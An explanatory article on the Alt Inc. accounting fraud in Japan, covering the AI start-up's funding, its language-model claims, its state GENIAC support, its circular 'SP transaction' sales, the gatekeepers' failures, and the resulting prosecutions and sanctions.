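# The Alt Inc. accounting fraud and what it showed about hype in AI startups

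## Why investors and the government backed Alt, 2014 to 2024

Alt Inc. (株式会社オルツ) was a Tokyo artificial intelligence company that sold AI Gijiroku, a service that transcribes and summarises meetings, and presented itself as a maker of Japanese language models. It listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange in October 2024 and was delisted within a year because 80% to 91% of the sales it had reported for each year from 2022 to 2024 were fictitious. Before that, venture capital firms in Japan and Singapore had invested roughly ¥6.7 billion in it, and Japan's economy ministry had twice selected it for support.

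Alt raised most of its venture money before ChatGPT existed. Some of its backing came later, because Japan wanted its own answer to ChatGPT and Alt offered one.

### The company and its money

Kazutaka Yonekura, a serial entrepreneur, founded Alt in November 2014 with ¥1 million of capital. He wanted to build "P.A.I." (personal artificial intelligence), a cloud-based digital copy of a person that would do their routine work. Alt's *有価証券報告書* (2025), its annual securities report for 2024, outlines a method of training an "average model" on data from a great many people, then distorting it with a small amount of one person's emails and posts until it reproduced that person's habits of thought and speech.

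For its first five years, Alt looked like a research company. It ran joint projects with Japanese and Vietnamese academics, won two contests for identifying names in Vietnamese text, and presented papers at two of the main conferences in computational linguistics. Alt released AI Gijiroku in January 2020, and by 2024 the business line built around it made up 88% of reported sales. List prices ranged from ¥1,500 a month for one person to ¥200,000 a month for a large company.

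JAFCO, one of Japan's oldest venture capital firms, led the first funding round of about ¥600 million in February 2016. Funds advised by SBI Investment, the venture arm of a Japanese financial group, were the main named backers of the next two rounds, about ¥600 million in 2017 and ¥1.3 billion in 2018. Vertex, a venture group tied to Singapore's state investor Temasek, led the largest of these rounds, about ¥4.2 billion, in May 2022, which Alt describes as Vertex's first investment in Japan. Keyence, a large maker of factory sensors, announced a capital and business alliance with Alt in September 2023.

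The table lists the later backing alongside figures from Alt's *事業計画及び成長可能性に関する事項* (2025), the business plan it published in March 2025. All the amounts come from Alt's own books, so they show what a backer would have seen but are not a reliable record of what happened.

| Year | Reported sales | Advertising | Research and development | Backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | ¥956m | ¥875m | ¥92m | |
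| 2022 | ¥2,666m | ¥2,678m | ¥99m | Vertex round |
| 2023 | ¥4,112m | ¥3,771m | ¥593m | Keyence alliance |
| 2024 | ¥6,057m | ¥4,580m | ¥1,360m | State computing support, stock market listing |

According to these figures, Alt, which had its own large language models, spent ¥99 million on research in 2022 and 27 times as much on advertising.

### The Growth Market and its gatekeepers

Alt listed on 11 October 2024 on the Growth Market, the exchange's section for young companies. It had lost ¥1.5 billion in 2023, but companies can list there while losing money if they can make a case for high growth. They have to publish that case as a business plan and keep it up to date.

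Three parties check such a company before it can sell shares to the public. An auditor checks the accounts. Alt's auditor, Shido, audited 2022 onwards but not 2021. A lead underwriter, the securities firm that sponsors the listing and sells the shares, examines the business and its forecasts. The exchange then does its own review, relying heavily on the work of the other two. Their job is to judge accounts, controls and plans, and none of them is really responsible for testing whether a language model is any good.

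Alt raised money through its listing, and its paid-in capital rose by about ¥4.4 billion during 2024. Based on its share prices between October and December, its market value was between ¥17 billion and ¥29 billion.

### Why Japan wanted its own models

A domestic language model is a large language model that a Japanese organisation builds in Japan. Part of the case for having one is that foreign models are trained mostly on English text and very little Japanese. NICT (2024), the state research institute for communications technology, made this point in slides from September 2024 and linked it to how well those models would convey Japan's positions and culture. NICT says it had limited its work on text-generating models to basic research because of the risks of disinformation and bias. It changed policy after ChatGPT appeared and began full-scale development in March 2023.

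The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) also had an economic concern, warning that Japan's deficit in digital services, such as cloud fees and licences, is growing as the country relies more on foreign providers. METI (2025) estimated that the deficit could reach about ¥10 trillion by 2030, more than the ¥6.9 trillion Japan spent on crude oil imports in 2021. The projection extends the growth of 2020 to 2023, so it is better read as a sign of the ministry's concern than as a forecast. Companies selling to Japanese customers also raised the issue of data control. In 2025, Alt advertised a computing service by saying that important data would stay inside Japan.

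The ministry thought Japanese developers lacked computing power. METI argued that only the few players in the world with enough of it could build competitive AI, and it set aside ¥29 billion to speed up development, including subsidised computing for promising start-ups. This led to GENIAC, the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge, which METI runs with NEDO, a state agency that funds industrial technology. GENIAC also offers help with data and a community where developers meet each other and possible customers.

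The terms that METI (2024) issued in July 2024 for the second round of applications required developers reserving cloud processors by one of the permitted routes to be able to sign with the cloud company within about a month of selection. The charge covered the whole reserved period, whether or not the developer used the processors. For the third round, in March 2025, METI told applicants that reviewers would consider the path to practical use, the novelty of the proposal, its target performance and how concretely the applicant had arranged its computing supply. The second-round reviewers may have weighed things differently. But these criteria mostly concern the applicant's plan, and a company could write a good one even if it had invented its customers.

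### Alt's place in GENIAC

Alt was one of 20 developers in the second round, along with a Toyota subsidiary, Ricoh and Preferred Networks, one of Japan's best-known AI firms. METI's *List of developers selected for the computational resource support program* gives Alt's project as "Research on World-Class Japanese Language Processing Technology Aimed at Realizing Personal AI". According to METI's *GENIAC Held a Kickoff Event for Selected Developers!* (2024), Alt's Yuta Hitomi described a model with 70 billion parameters that would answer as accurately as GPT-4. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size. Hitomi spoke at the kickoff event on 10 October 2024, the day before Alt's shares began trading.

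NEDO's formal grant decision took effect on 21 October. Alt announced that day, in *オルツ、経済産業省およびNEDOによる国内生成AIの開発力強化プロジェクト「GENIAC」に採択* (2024), that it would use processors with a total cost of about ¥790 million and would also receive help towards building a dataset. No public figure seems to exist for how much of this computing cost the state paid.

Alt then disappeared from the programme's public pages. When the second-round developers presented their results on 9 June 2025, about two months after the accounting suspicions surfaced, METI (2025) reported that 19 companies took part and gave no reason for Alt's absence. A newer copy of the ministry's kickoff report (METI, 2024) still introduces comments from 20 developers but contains only 19, with Hitomi's removed. Neither METI nor NEDO appears to have explained whether it stopped Alt's support or asked for any of it back. GENIAC continued,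 and METI's *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models* (2026) announced a fourth round in June 2026.

### What Alt claimed for its models

Alt called its models LHTM. The first, a prototype that could handle short texts, dates to September 2021, according to Alt's securities report. LHTM-2 followed in February 2023, and Alt said the model powered AI Gijiroku's summaries. Two lightweight versions, LHTM-OPT and LHTM-OPT2, came out in October 2023 and October 2024.

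Developers normally give a model's size as a parameter count. Alt listed LHTM-2's size as "large" and the lightweight models' as "small", and left the first model's blank. Its business plan has the first model starting in 2019 on one slide and in 2021 on another. The same plan lists a future model with a target of more than a trillion parameters.

Some of Alt's benchmark claims were better supported than others. In October 2023 Alt announced that LHTM-OPT had the highest score on Rakuda, a test of Japanese models, based on its own comparison with the scores then public. That is a reasonable kind of claim, since an outside group, YuzuAI, built the test. A year later Alt announced that LHTM-OPT2 had the "world's highest accuracy" among lightweight models at answering Japanese questions with the help of retrieved documents. In a footnote to the business plan, Alt explains that it built the test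 set itself from Japanese Wikipedia and compared LHTM-OPT2 only with models within Japan of up to 10 billion parameters.

The speed record also needs qualifying. Working with SambaNova, an American chip company, Alt measured an average of 500 tokens (word fragments) a second. It acknowledged that another chip company, Cerebras, had reached 2,148, but claimed the record among models made only for Japanese. Such speeds depend a good deal on the chips.

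Alt also tested its own speech recognition, which mattered more to the product it was selling. In an ordinary office, its specialised engine got 95.25% of characters right on 394 samples of building-trade speech, against 87.08% for its general engine; on 124 medical samples, the figures were 97.80% and 91.42%. The gains may well be genuine, but both engines were Alt's, and a customer choosing a transcription service would want to know how Alt did against its rivals. Alt's *オルツ、LLMハルシネーションの自動評価エンジンを開発* (2024) reports 72% accuracy for a tool that detects false statements by language models, again in an experiment by Alt, on a test set it had adapted from a public one.

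Alt also set a prominent target for its "Sync rate", the share of a given person that a digital copy reproduces. It aimed to pass 1% in 2026, while reserving the right to change the formula for calculating it.

Outsiders had some ways to assess Alt's technology. The conference papers were public, and from March 2024 Alt offered a model through Amazon's cloud marketplace, where a sceptic could in principle have tried it. But even an excellent model would not have shown that thousands of companies were paying for AI Gijiroku, and neither would a polished demonstration or a place in GENIAC. A company can have a good product and hardly any customers. This is partly why "AI-washing", which means misleading people about whether or how well a company uses AI, is an awkward label for the case.

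The business plan included some customer figures, but their meaning depends on what Alt counted as an account. For 2023 Alt reported 23,751 paid accounts and ¥3.8 billion of AI Gijiroku sales, or about ¥161,000 per account. That average is plausible if an account is a customer contract, since it falls between the yearly prices of the personal plan (¥16,500) and the team plan (¥327,800). It looks far too high if an account is one seat, because the team plan starts at ten seats.

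Alt's reported share of the market should have raised more doubts. The company cited a forecast by Yano Research Institute, a Japanese market research firm, that the whole domestic speech-recognition market would be worth ¥18.5 billion in 2023. Alt, a start-up with a couple of dozen permanent employees, was reporting sales equal to about a fifth of that. The forecast was from 2022 and left out features such as AI summaries, so the mismatch alone proves nothing. Alt presented the mismatch to investors as a sign that it was expanding the market.

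### Did the appetite for domestic models bring the money in?

The false sales began by 2021. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and GENIAC began after that, so the rush for domestic AI models cannot have started the fraud.

It also explains little of the venture money. The first three rounds closed before AI Gijiroku existed, when Alt was pitching digital copies of people. The Vertex round continued into 2023, but about 84% of the shares in it had been issued by the end of 2022. Vertex is Singaporean and had no patriotic reason to want a Japanese model, though it could have expected Japanese customers to want one. In the spring of 2022 it would have seen a company whose reported sales had gone from ¥56 million to ¥956 million in a year, in accounts that no auditor had yet checked. Growth like that attracts venture capital in any industry. The dates and amounts are only circumstantial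 evidence of what investors believed, but they suggest that the reported sales were the attraction.

Alt's supporters also made a mainly commercial case for it, rather than a national one. Koichi Hashida, a University of Tokyo professor and technical adviser to Alt, argued in the business plan that personal agents that choose and buy things for their owners are AI's strongest use, and an enormously profitable one. He was not neutral, but his argument would apply equally to a company in California.

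Language models only partly explain the government's support. METI first chose Alt in 2018 for J-Startup, its scheme for promoting promising young companies. That choice had nothing to do with language models, though GENIAC clearly did. Even in 2024, Alt's pitch relied as much on Japan's shortage of workers as on the Japanese language. A month before listing, Alt tied its plan to free people from unproductive labour to the problems facing the Japanese government and Japanese companies, in *オルツ、各界のトップメンバーとともに日本のGDP上昇に資するラウンドテーブルを開始* (2024). It also told GENIAC's audience that personal AI would make up for missing labour.

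The appetite for domestic models could have helped Alt to list, since by then it had a Japanese model with a top benchmark score. The GENIAC selection probably came too late to matter much to the listing. METI announced it on 10 October, after the gatekeepers had cleared the company and the underwriter had priced and placed the shares, as happens before any listing. But people who later bought shares on the open market could read that the government had chosen Alt to help build Japan's AI. In its March 2025 business plan, Alt used GENIAC to advertise a new data-centre business and listed the selection as a past success under the heading "lobbying".

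## How Alt invented its sales and passed review, 2021 to 2024

Most of the sales that attracted Alt's backers were paid for with Alt's own money. Alt paid advertising agencies, the agencies passed money to firms that resold AI Gijiroku, and the resellers spent it on licences from Alt. These were round-trip transactions, in which a company's money goes out as a cost and returns through intermediaries as sales. People at Alt called them "SP transactions".

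Alt appointed a third-party committee to investigate the scheme. Japanese companies use these panels of outside lawyers and accountants to investigate their own misconduct and report publicly. Alt released the committee's report on 28 July 2025, and the Tokyo Stock Exchange summarised it two days later in its notice delisting Alt. The committee found that senior executives had taken part in the scheme and that the false sales ran from about June 2021 to March 2025. These false sales made up roughly 80% to 90% of the sales Alt reported for 2021 to 2024.

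The committee also found that Alt had booked licence sales to resellers without issuing the accounts the licences were for. In a notice that June, Alt had admitted only that some paid accounts might not have been in use. That could have meant that customers bought the service and didn't use it, which was impossible for accounts Alt had never created.

### One trip round the loop

Take a software company with ¥20 million of real sales and ¥50 million of real costs. These are round numbers for illustration, not Alt's, and they leave out tax. The company wants to look bigger, so it does the following:

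1. It pays an advertising agency ¥110 million under an advertising contract.
2. The agency keeps ¥5 million and passes ¥105 million to a reseller.
3. The reseller keeps ¥5 million and pays the company ¥100 million for software licences.
4. The company records ¥110 million of advertising and ¥100 million of sales. Nobody uses the licences.

| | Real business | Added by the loop | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
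| Sales | ¥20m | ¥100m | ¥120m |
| Advertising | ¥5m | ¥110m | ¥115m |
| Other costs | ¥45m | – | ¥45m |
| Profit | −¥30m | −¥10m | −¥40m |
| Change in cash | −¥30m | −¥10m | −¥40m |

The company now reports six times its real sales, so 83% of its reported sales are false. Its loss has grown by a third because it really pays the intermediaries' fees. A company can list on the Growth Market despite a loss, and heavy advertising is a respectable reason for a young company to lose money, although the scheme would not help a company trying to look profitable.

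The company can also send the same cash round again. If a trip takes a month, a pot of ¥110 million, topped up to cover fees, can produce ¥1.2 billion of sales in a year. But fake sales have to keep growing if the company wants to report growth and its real business stays flat. Suppose it reports sales of ¥120 million, of which ¥20 million are real. To report 50% growth the next year, it needs ¥180 million, so its fake sales must rise from ¥100 million to ¥160 million. The fees grow too, and the company can't keep this going for long without new money from investors.

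Alt's accounts followed much the same pattern. In a half-year report filed in February 2026, Alt gave corrected figures for 2024. The ordinary loss, a Japanese measure that leaves out one-off items and tax, fell from ¥2,413 million in the false accounts to ¥2,128 million in the corrected ones, so by that measure the fraud had made Alt look worse. The net loss rose from ¥2,694 million to ¥2,939 million, presumably because of write-offs. The cash figures were the same in both versions, with ¥2,419 million flowing out of operations and ¥4,618 million in hand at the end of the year.

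The corrected accounts show that Alt had sent about ¥13.7 billion through the loop by the end of 2024 and received about ¥11.9 billion back. Some of the difference was still in transit. Alt treated ¥1.57 billion as unrecoverable, about a tenth of everything it had sent out by June 2025.

A second-hand account, 楊 (2026), *日本環保新創驚爆騙局！前社長涉詐11億日圓遭逮捕，疑財報造假20年*, suggests that much less money went missing. It cites figures from Tokyo prosecutors of about ¥13.8 billion paid to agencies and ¥13.7 billion recovered as sales. These figures and those in Alt's filing may cover different periods and payments. The filing is the better guide to the total, but it does not show how much of the missing money the intermediaries kept as fees.

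### How much of the sales was false

Japan's securities watchdog, the Securities and Exchange Surveillance Commission, compared Alt's reported sales with its actual sales in its request for prosecutors to act, *Accusation Regarding the Submission of False Securities Registration Statements* (2025). The last two columns below are calculated from its figures.

| Period | Reported sales | Actual sales | False sales | False share |
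|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | ¥2,666m | ¥243m | ¥2,423m | 91% |
| 2023 | ¥4,112m | ¥395m | ¥3,717m | 90% |
| First half of 2024 | ¥2,844m | ¥498m | ¥2,346m | 82% |
| Full year 2024 | ¥6,057m | ¥1,090m | ¥4,967m | 82% |

The first three rows come from the document Alt filed on 5 September 2024 to sell shares to the public. The last comes from its March 2025 annual report, when it was already listed.

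Published totals for the false sales differ mostly because they count different things. The three full years in the table add up to ¥11.1 billion, while the third-party committee's total is ¥11.9 billion because it also covers 2021. Alt reported sales of ¥956 million for 2021, so the difference of about ¥0.8 billion is consistent with the committee's finding that 80% to 90% of sales were false.

Alt corrected its 2024 sales to ¥876 million, which is ¥214 million less than the watchdog's figure and raises the false share to 86%. For the first half of that year, Alt's figure was ¥400 million and the watchdog's was ¥498 million. The burden of proof may explain the difference. A watchdog building a criminal case would count only the sales it could prove were false, while a company correcting its books might remove any sale it could no longer support.

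Alt's real sales were also growing, and by a larger percentage than its reported sales. On the watchdog's figures, they rose by 62% in 2023 and 176% in 2024, against reported rises of 54% and 47%. But the company was still very small, with real sales of ¥395 million in the last full year before listing. Some of its later sales also had little to do with AI, because they came from a transcription service with human typists that Alt had bought in June 2023. In the first half of 2025, excluding the circular sales, the business line that included AI Gijiroku brought in ¥128 million and the human service ¥102 million. The AI figure probably understates earlier demand, because Alt ended its sales activities that May, after the scandal had begun, but it is far below the billions of yen that Alt had been reporting.

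### Why the paperwork looked genuine

Alt really did receive money for its invented sales, so a bank asked to confirm its balance could have done so truthfully. Its contracts and invoices were also with real companies. In a cruder fraud, a company invents a customer and then has to explain why the customer never pays. Unpaid invoices pile up, or somebody forges a bank statement, and an auditor can discover the forgery by writing to the bank.

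Auditors and analysts also look for companies whose profits never turn into cash. Alt reported an ordinary loss of ¥670 million in 2022, when its operations used ¥781 million in cash, and a loss of ¥1,498 million in 2023, when they used ¥1,689 million. The figures for each year were close enough that comparing them would have reassured auditors and analysts.

Selling software made the fraud easier. A company that pretends to sell machines needs machines, or at least a warehouse, in case somebody visits, but a licence for any kind of software costs nothing to make and leaves no stock to inspect. Selling through resellers gave Alt an innocent reason why one firm paid for the service and another used it. It could also explain how Alt, which had 16 permanent employees at the end of 2023, reported more than ¥4 billion in sales that year.

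A reviewer also could not have learned much by asking around inside the company. The commission accused four people: the president, the chief financial officer, the manager who oversaw sales and the manager who oversaw accounting. An auditor testing a suspicious sale would normally ask the sales side for the contract and the accounting side for the entry, then take any remaining doubts to the chief financial officer. At Alt, those questions would have gone to members of the accused group.

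Some of what went on in that group came out in court in 2026. The former finance chief, Yusuke Hioki, admitted the charges on 17 July, according to 倉沢 (2026), *【詳報】｢オルツ粉飾事件｣元CFOの初公判で検察が明かした不正に加担した企業名と循環取引を指摘した監査法人名*, a report for the business magazine Toyo Keizai. Prosecutors named the agencies and resellers, which the committee had identified only by letter, and described how Alt had adapted the scheme to avoid discovery.

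Hioki took questions for two hours on 7 September. He had joined in October 2021, a few months after the loop began, and prosecutors said Yonekura explained it to him that autumn. According to *｢容疑者Xでお願いします｣* (倉沢, 2026), Hioki said Yonekura called it a groundbreaking scheme and told him experts had confirmed there was no problem. He described a culture of making whatever did not exist, in a company where employees looked to the right if the president did.

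Hioki had an obvious interest in portraying Yonekura as the driving force, and prosecutors challenged him over contradictions in his account. He may have been reassured at the start, as he claimed, but that would not explain his conduct over the following three years. As finance chief, he could see both the payments to agencies and the receipts from resellers, so he was better placed than any outsider to notice that they were the same money.

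### The change of auditor

An earlier auditor raised the possibility that Alt's sales were round-trip transactions. Alt then replaced that auditor with Shido, a smaller firm.

A company listing in Japan generally needs clean audits for its last two financial years. For Alt's listing in October 2024, those years were 2022 and 2023. An auditor that refused to accept the sales could have stopped the listing or delayed it by years, so Alt had a strong reason to find one that would accept them.

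Large Japanese audit firms had been short of staff and were turning start-ups away, and smaller firms took on many of them, so Alt's change to a small firm was not damning by itself. The reason for the change mattered more. Japan's 2013 standard on fraud risk in audits expects the incoming firm to ask about suspected fraud and the outgoing firm to share what it knows. Shido therefore had a way to learn what the previous auditor knew, which was the most useful information anyone outside the scheme had.

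The usual tests would have misled Shido. To test sales, auditors match a sample of invoices to contracts and bank receipts, and ask customers to confirm what they bought or still owe. A reseller in the loop had signed a contract and sent the money, and could confirm both, so more of these tests would have given Shido more confidence in the sales.

The Japanese Institute of Certified Public Accountants also inquired into the auditor, Shido, and reported no important deficiencies. It later disciplined Shido, in 2026, over its audits of Alt. Perhaps Shido's files had looked respectable, which would raise doubts about how much such an inquiry can find by reading files.

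### Daiwa and the exchange

Daiwa Securities, the lead underwriter, had to both examine Alt and sell its shares. In the September 2024 filing, Alt expected to raise about ¥3.25 billion from new shares, while existing holders would sell shares worth ¥765 million. A further ¥689 million of shares could be sold if demand was strong. Daiwa's affiliates would offer some of the new shares to investors in Europe and Asia.

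The sales history in that filing was false, but Daiwa received it with an auditor's approval. An underwriter questions management about customers, competitors and next year's plan rather than repeating the audit. Every answer Alt gave about growth had to be consistent with sales that mostly did not exist. A forecast can look cautious when it continues the trend of three years of false sales.

Japanese courts have ruled in a similar case on how far an underwriter may rely on the auditor. FOI, a maker of chip-making equipment, listed in 2009 with almost entirely invented sales. In 2020 the Supreme Court held FOI's lead underwriter liable to investors, because an underwriter that comes across serious reasons to doubt an audit has to investigate them. Daiwa's legal position therefore depends heavily on what it knew about the first auditor's departure. If it knew of the suspicion, Shido's approval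 was a poor reason to stop asking questions. Daiwa has a much better case if Alt hid the suspicion, though it could still have asked to speak to the firm that left.

The exchange was the last to review Alt and the furthest from the evidence. It required Alt to swear an oath as part of its application, and Alt's breach of that oath later became the exchange's formal ground for delisting it. The oath was no use as a test beforehand, because people who had invented 90% of a year's sales would also be willing to swear a false oath.

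Daiwa and the exchange both relied on Shido's audit, so much of the review depended on documents from companies that took part in the circular transactions.

### Checks that could have exposed the loop

The quickest check was to compare licences sold with accounts issued. AI Gijiroku was an online service, so Alt's systems held a record of each account and could have recorded when somebody last used it. An auditor who took a month's reseller invoices and asked to see the matching accounts would have found many missing. Alt could have faked the records or created thousands of empty accounts, but it would then have needed plausible meetings to put in them every month, and matching computing bills.

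Calls to end customers would have been harder to fake. A reseller that had really bought ¥100 million of licences would have sold them on to other customers. The reviewer would have needed to choose names from the full list and find the telephone numbers independently, because a reference supplied by Alt would have been weak evidence.

Anybody with the accounts could have made a third check, by setting costs beside sales:

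| Year | Advertising as a share of reported sales | Advertising plus research as a share of reported sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 92% | 101% |
| 2022 | 100% | 104% |
| 2023 | 92% | 106% |
| 2024 | 76% | 98% |

Reported sales grew more than sixfold over these years, and advertising and research costs together stayed within a few per cent of the sales figure. In 2024 advertising fell as a share of sales while research rose, which suggests that Alt had begun to send some of the money out as research spending. On its own, the fall in advertising's share would suggest a healthy subscription business, where advertising should become a smaller share of sales as existing customers renew.

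Alt sent out about ¥13.7 billion through the loop by the end of 2024, but reported only ¥11.9 billion of advertising for the four years, or about ¥13.1 billion with consumption tax. This gap is further evidence that Alt probably recorded some of the money under another heading, most likely research.

Ratios like these do not prove fraud, because many honest start-ups spend all they earn on growth, but they do give a reviewer reason to ask where the advertisements ran. Alt reported ¥3.8 billion of advertising in 2023, and a real campaign of that size would have left broadcast schedules, online advertising records and invoices from media companies. The corrected accounts for the first half of 2025 show only ¥52 million of advertising. Alt had less to advertise after the scandal broke in April, but the loop had run until March, so the low figure also suggests that little of the earlier spending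 bought advertisements.

In the gatekeepers' defence, collusion with outside firms is hard to detect. Auditors rely on a customer's confirmation of a sale because a customer would normally object to an invoice for something it never ordered. Alt's resellers had no reason to object, because they were paying with money that had come from Alt. Prosecutors can trace a payment through the accounts of an agency and a reseller, but an auditor usually cannot, because those firms are not its clients and do not have to show it their accounts.

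That explains why the contracts and bank receipts fooled people. It is less convincing as an explanation of why the missing user accounts didn't expose the fraud, since that evidence was on Alt's own systems and could be checked without help from any agency or reseller. The earlier auditor had no special powers, yet it came to suspect round trips. Shido may have faced a better-disguised version of the loop, but it was also in a position to ask its predecessor what had gone wrong.

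## How the fraud came out and who was punished, April 2025 to December 2026

In April 2025, six months after Alt listed, the Securities and Exchange Surveillance Commission searched premises connected with the company, and suspicions of accounting fraud became public. Jiji Press' *AI Developer Alt Ex-Execs Arrested over Window-Dressing* (2025) describes the investigation as compulsory, which means a judge had issued warrants for it, so the commission must have had some evidence before April.

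Neither the commission nor the prosecutors appear to have said where that evidence came from, but the most likely source is a tip-off. On 8 October 2025 JPX, the group that owns the Tokyo Stock Exchange, met auditors and underwriters to discuss recent scandals at newly listed companies. In JPX's *IPO Liaison Meeting Minutes of Fourth Meeting* (2025), a listing examination manager named Hayase says that when misconduct surfaces after a listing, somebody must have given information to the authorities or others involved. Hayase was speaking generally and would not discuss individual cases. In Alt's case, many people could have given information, including staff at the agencies and resellers.

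### From the committee's report to the delisting

On 25 July Alt disclosed that it had received the third-party committee's report, and the exchange put Alt's shares under supervision, a public warning that it might delist them. Alt published the findings on 28 July. Yonekura resigned as president that day, and Hioki, the finance chief, replaced him. On 30 July Alt announced that it had applied to the Tokyo District Court for civil rehabilitation, a procedure that lets an insolvent company keep operating while it agrees a repayment plan with its creditors. The Japan Times reported debts of about ¥2.4 billion and said Alt hoped to find a sponsor to take over its business.

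The Tokyo Stock Exchange announced Alt's delisting on 30 July too. Five days earlier, it had named two possible grounds: false statements in Alt's filings so serious that only immediate delisting would keep order in the market, and a serious breach of Alt's listing oath. The exchange's *TSE Decision on Delisting, etc* (2025) relies on the oath alone. The exchange reasoned that most of the sales in the application documents, which covered 2021 to 2023, were false, so Alt had obtained listing approval improperly. This ground did not require the exchange to argue about what harm Alt would do by staying listed.

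Shareholders had a month to sell before the delisting took effect on 31 August. Civil rehabilitation normally leaves a company's management in place, so Hioki ran Alt for its first weeks under court protection. He stepped down at an extraordinary shareholders' meeting in September, according to The Japan Times. He has since admitted the charges against him.

### What creditors and shareholders recovered

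The sponsor rescue Alt had hoped for did not save the company. 楊 reports, second-hand, that Alt's rehabilitation plan became final on 30 January 2026. Creditors were to receive 31% of what Alt owed them, or more if extra money turned up, and Alt would then be liquidated. If their claims matched the debts reported in July 2025, creditors would receive about ¥740 million at that rate and lose about ¥1.7 billion.

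Shareholders rank behind creditors, so they can expect nothing from the liquidation. 楊 says the shares fell from about ¥600 after the listing to below ¥100, a loss of more than 80%.

倉沢 (2026), in *オルツ､一獲千金のIPOで目が曇り不正を見逃したプロたちの"実力" ｢売り抜けたVC｣｢損したVC｣はどこか？*, divides the venture funds into those that sold in time and those that lost money. Funds that sold at the inflated price left the loss with whoever bought their shares. One venture capitalist recalled Yonekura asking for an investment in 2021. The investor had heard talk of unpaid bills and bullying at a company Yonekura used to run, but took the meeting because large funds had already backed Alt and its valuation was high. The investor then felt that something was wrong. This is one person's recollection, and hindsight may have sharpened it, but it suggests that the names of earlier backers could outweigh a bad reputation.

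Under Japanese securities law, people who bought shares in the offering can bring claims against Alt, its officers, the shareholders who sold, the auditor and the lead underwriter, Daiwa. Outsiders can generally avoid liability by showing that they did not know the figures were false and took proper care. Alt cannot pay its debts in full, so Daiwa would be an obvious target for a claim. No regulator appears to have penalised Daiwa over Alt, and no court seems to have ruled on whether it owes investors anything.

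Prosecutors have also not charged any of the agencies or resellers so far, though they named several of them at Hioki's first hearing. They charged only Alt and four of its own people. The advertising company ADK Marketing Solutions told 倉沢 that it was not in a position to comment. Being named in someone else's trial does not prove that a firm did anything wrong, and an agency might have passed money on without knowing that it would return to Alt as sales. It is harder to see how a reseller could have paid repeatedly for licences without noticing that it never received the accounts.

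Hioki's second hearing touched on ¥500 million in damages and a flat to be given up, according to 倉沢. Even if all ¥500 million were paid to Alt's creditors, they would still be more than ¥1 billion short.

### The prosecutions

Tokyo prosecutors arrested Yonekura, Hioki and two managers on 9 October 2025. The Securities and Exchange Surveillance Commission filed its formal accusation against the four and Alt on 28 October, and prosecutors charged all five. The case concerns the false sales figures in the September 2024 filing for the share sale and the March 2025 annual report.

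| Defendant | Prosecutors asked for | Sentence | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katsuya Asai, former executive officer | 3 years | 3 years, suspended for 5 | Final |
| Takayuki Ariizumi, former accounting chief | 3 years | 3 years, suspended for 5 | Final |
| Alt | ¥300m fine | ¥300m fine | Alt appealed |
| Yusuke Hioki, former finance chief | 4 years | 2½ years in prison | Sentenced 8 December 2026 |
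| Kazutaka Yonekura, founder | – | – | Trial not begun by 10 September 2026 |

The managers received longer sentences than Hioki, but they will not go to prison unless they reoffend during the five-year suspension. Three years is the longest term a Japanese court can suspend.

Judge Shoji Miyata sentenced the two managers and Alt on 25 May 2026. He said the proportion of false sales was extremely high, the effect on the stock market was huge, and Alt had won a listing it should not have had. According to Jiji Press' *Ex-Execs of AI Developer Alt Found Guilty over Window-Dressing*, he called the managers' part in the crime indispensable but suspended their sentences because "they were only in a position to receive instructions".

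Hioki similarly blamed the influence of his own superior, Yonekura. Saitama Shimbun's *オルツ粉飾、元ＣＦＯに実刑判決* (2026) reports that the Tokyo District Court still sentenced him to prison. His sentence was well under the four years that prosecutors wanted, so the court may have accepted some of his account, though his guilty plea could also explain the difference.

Hioki's public role fits poorly with the picture of him as a follower. He appeared beside Yonekura at the press conference for the listing, and a private investor remembered him as a fluent, persuasive presenter. He also agreed to lead the company after Yonekura resigned. He did much more than process invoices, though none of this shows who designed the scheme.

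Yonekura has yet to give his side at a trial. Much of what the public has heard about his role comes from prosecutors and from Hioki, who gains by blaming him. The committee found that senior executives took part, but it could not rule on criminal guilt, and the verdicts on his colleagues do not determine whether he is guilty.

### The sanctions on Shido

On 2 September 2026 the Japanese Institute of Certified Public Accountants suspended Shido's membership rights for three months. The two partners who had signed Alt's audit reports had theirs suspended for seven months, and the institute asked the head of the Financial Services Agency, Japan's financial regulator, to discipline them too. The request could matter more than the suspensions, because the regulator can stop an accountant from practising and a suspension of membership rights does not.

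The institute had earlier reviewed Shido and found no important deficiencies. Two days after the sanctions, its chairman, Shigeto Minami, told a press conference that the institute had believed there was no problem with audit quality and must sincerely reflect on this (小島, 2026, *オルツ不正会計､見逃した監査法人シドーに懲戒処分*).

The institute may have reached such different conclusions because it runs two kinds of review. It uses quality control reviews to check how a firm manages its audits in general, and individual case reviews to investigate suspected misconduct in particular work and decide whether to discipline anyone. The clean result probably came from a quality control review, and a firm with good manuals and training can still accept bad evidence from one client. That is only a partial defence, because the institute also uses these reviews to maintain trust in audits, and investors would reasonably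 take a clean result as reassurance.

Other auditors have also criticised Shido's position. At the October 2025 meeting, one said that companies usually change auditors because of poor communication or a bad fit, but that Alt was a rare case because round trips were suspected, and the incoming firm should have been especially vigilant.

### Do the penalties match the gains?

Alt's ¥300 million fine is about 9% of what it expected to raise from new shares when it listed, and less than half the ¥700 million maximum that 楊 gives for a company. It is still 30 times the fine that the Tokyo District Court gave a listed maker of children's clothes in September 2024. That company was fined ¥10 million for using invented sales to turn an operating loss of ¥70 million into a profit of ¥64 million.

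But a fine is a poor way to punish an insolvent company. Alt's fine equals about 40% of the estimated payout to its creditors. If it came out of the same money, the creditors would in effect be paying it. If it ranked behind their claims, Alt might never pay much of it.

The underwriters and auditors at the October meeting mostly wanted to punish executives instead. One underwriter said the existing penalties were mainly minor fines, which might be too small compared with the benefits of going public, and suggested confiscating the proceeds of the offering. Another wanted limits on executives' share sales. An auditor proposed that the exchange refuse to list any company involving a guilty executive. Another auditor recalled an American chief executive who asked for a thorough audit before a Nasdaq listing because he would go to jail if fraud came out later.

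To compare these measures, suppose an executive expects to make ¥500 million by selling shares after a fraudulent listing, thinks there is a 50% chance of getting caught, and faces a fine of ¥10 million, which 楊 says is the maximum for an individual.

- If the executive keeps the money even when caught, prison and disgrace must feel as bad as losing ¥990 million before the fraud stops being worthwhile.
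- If a court confiscates the money, ¥490 million is enough.
- If a ban on early sales raises the chance of discovery before the executive can sell to 80%, the figure falls to ¥115 million.

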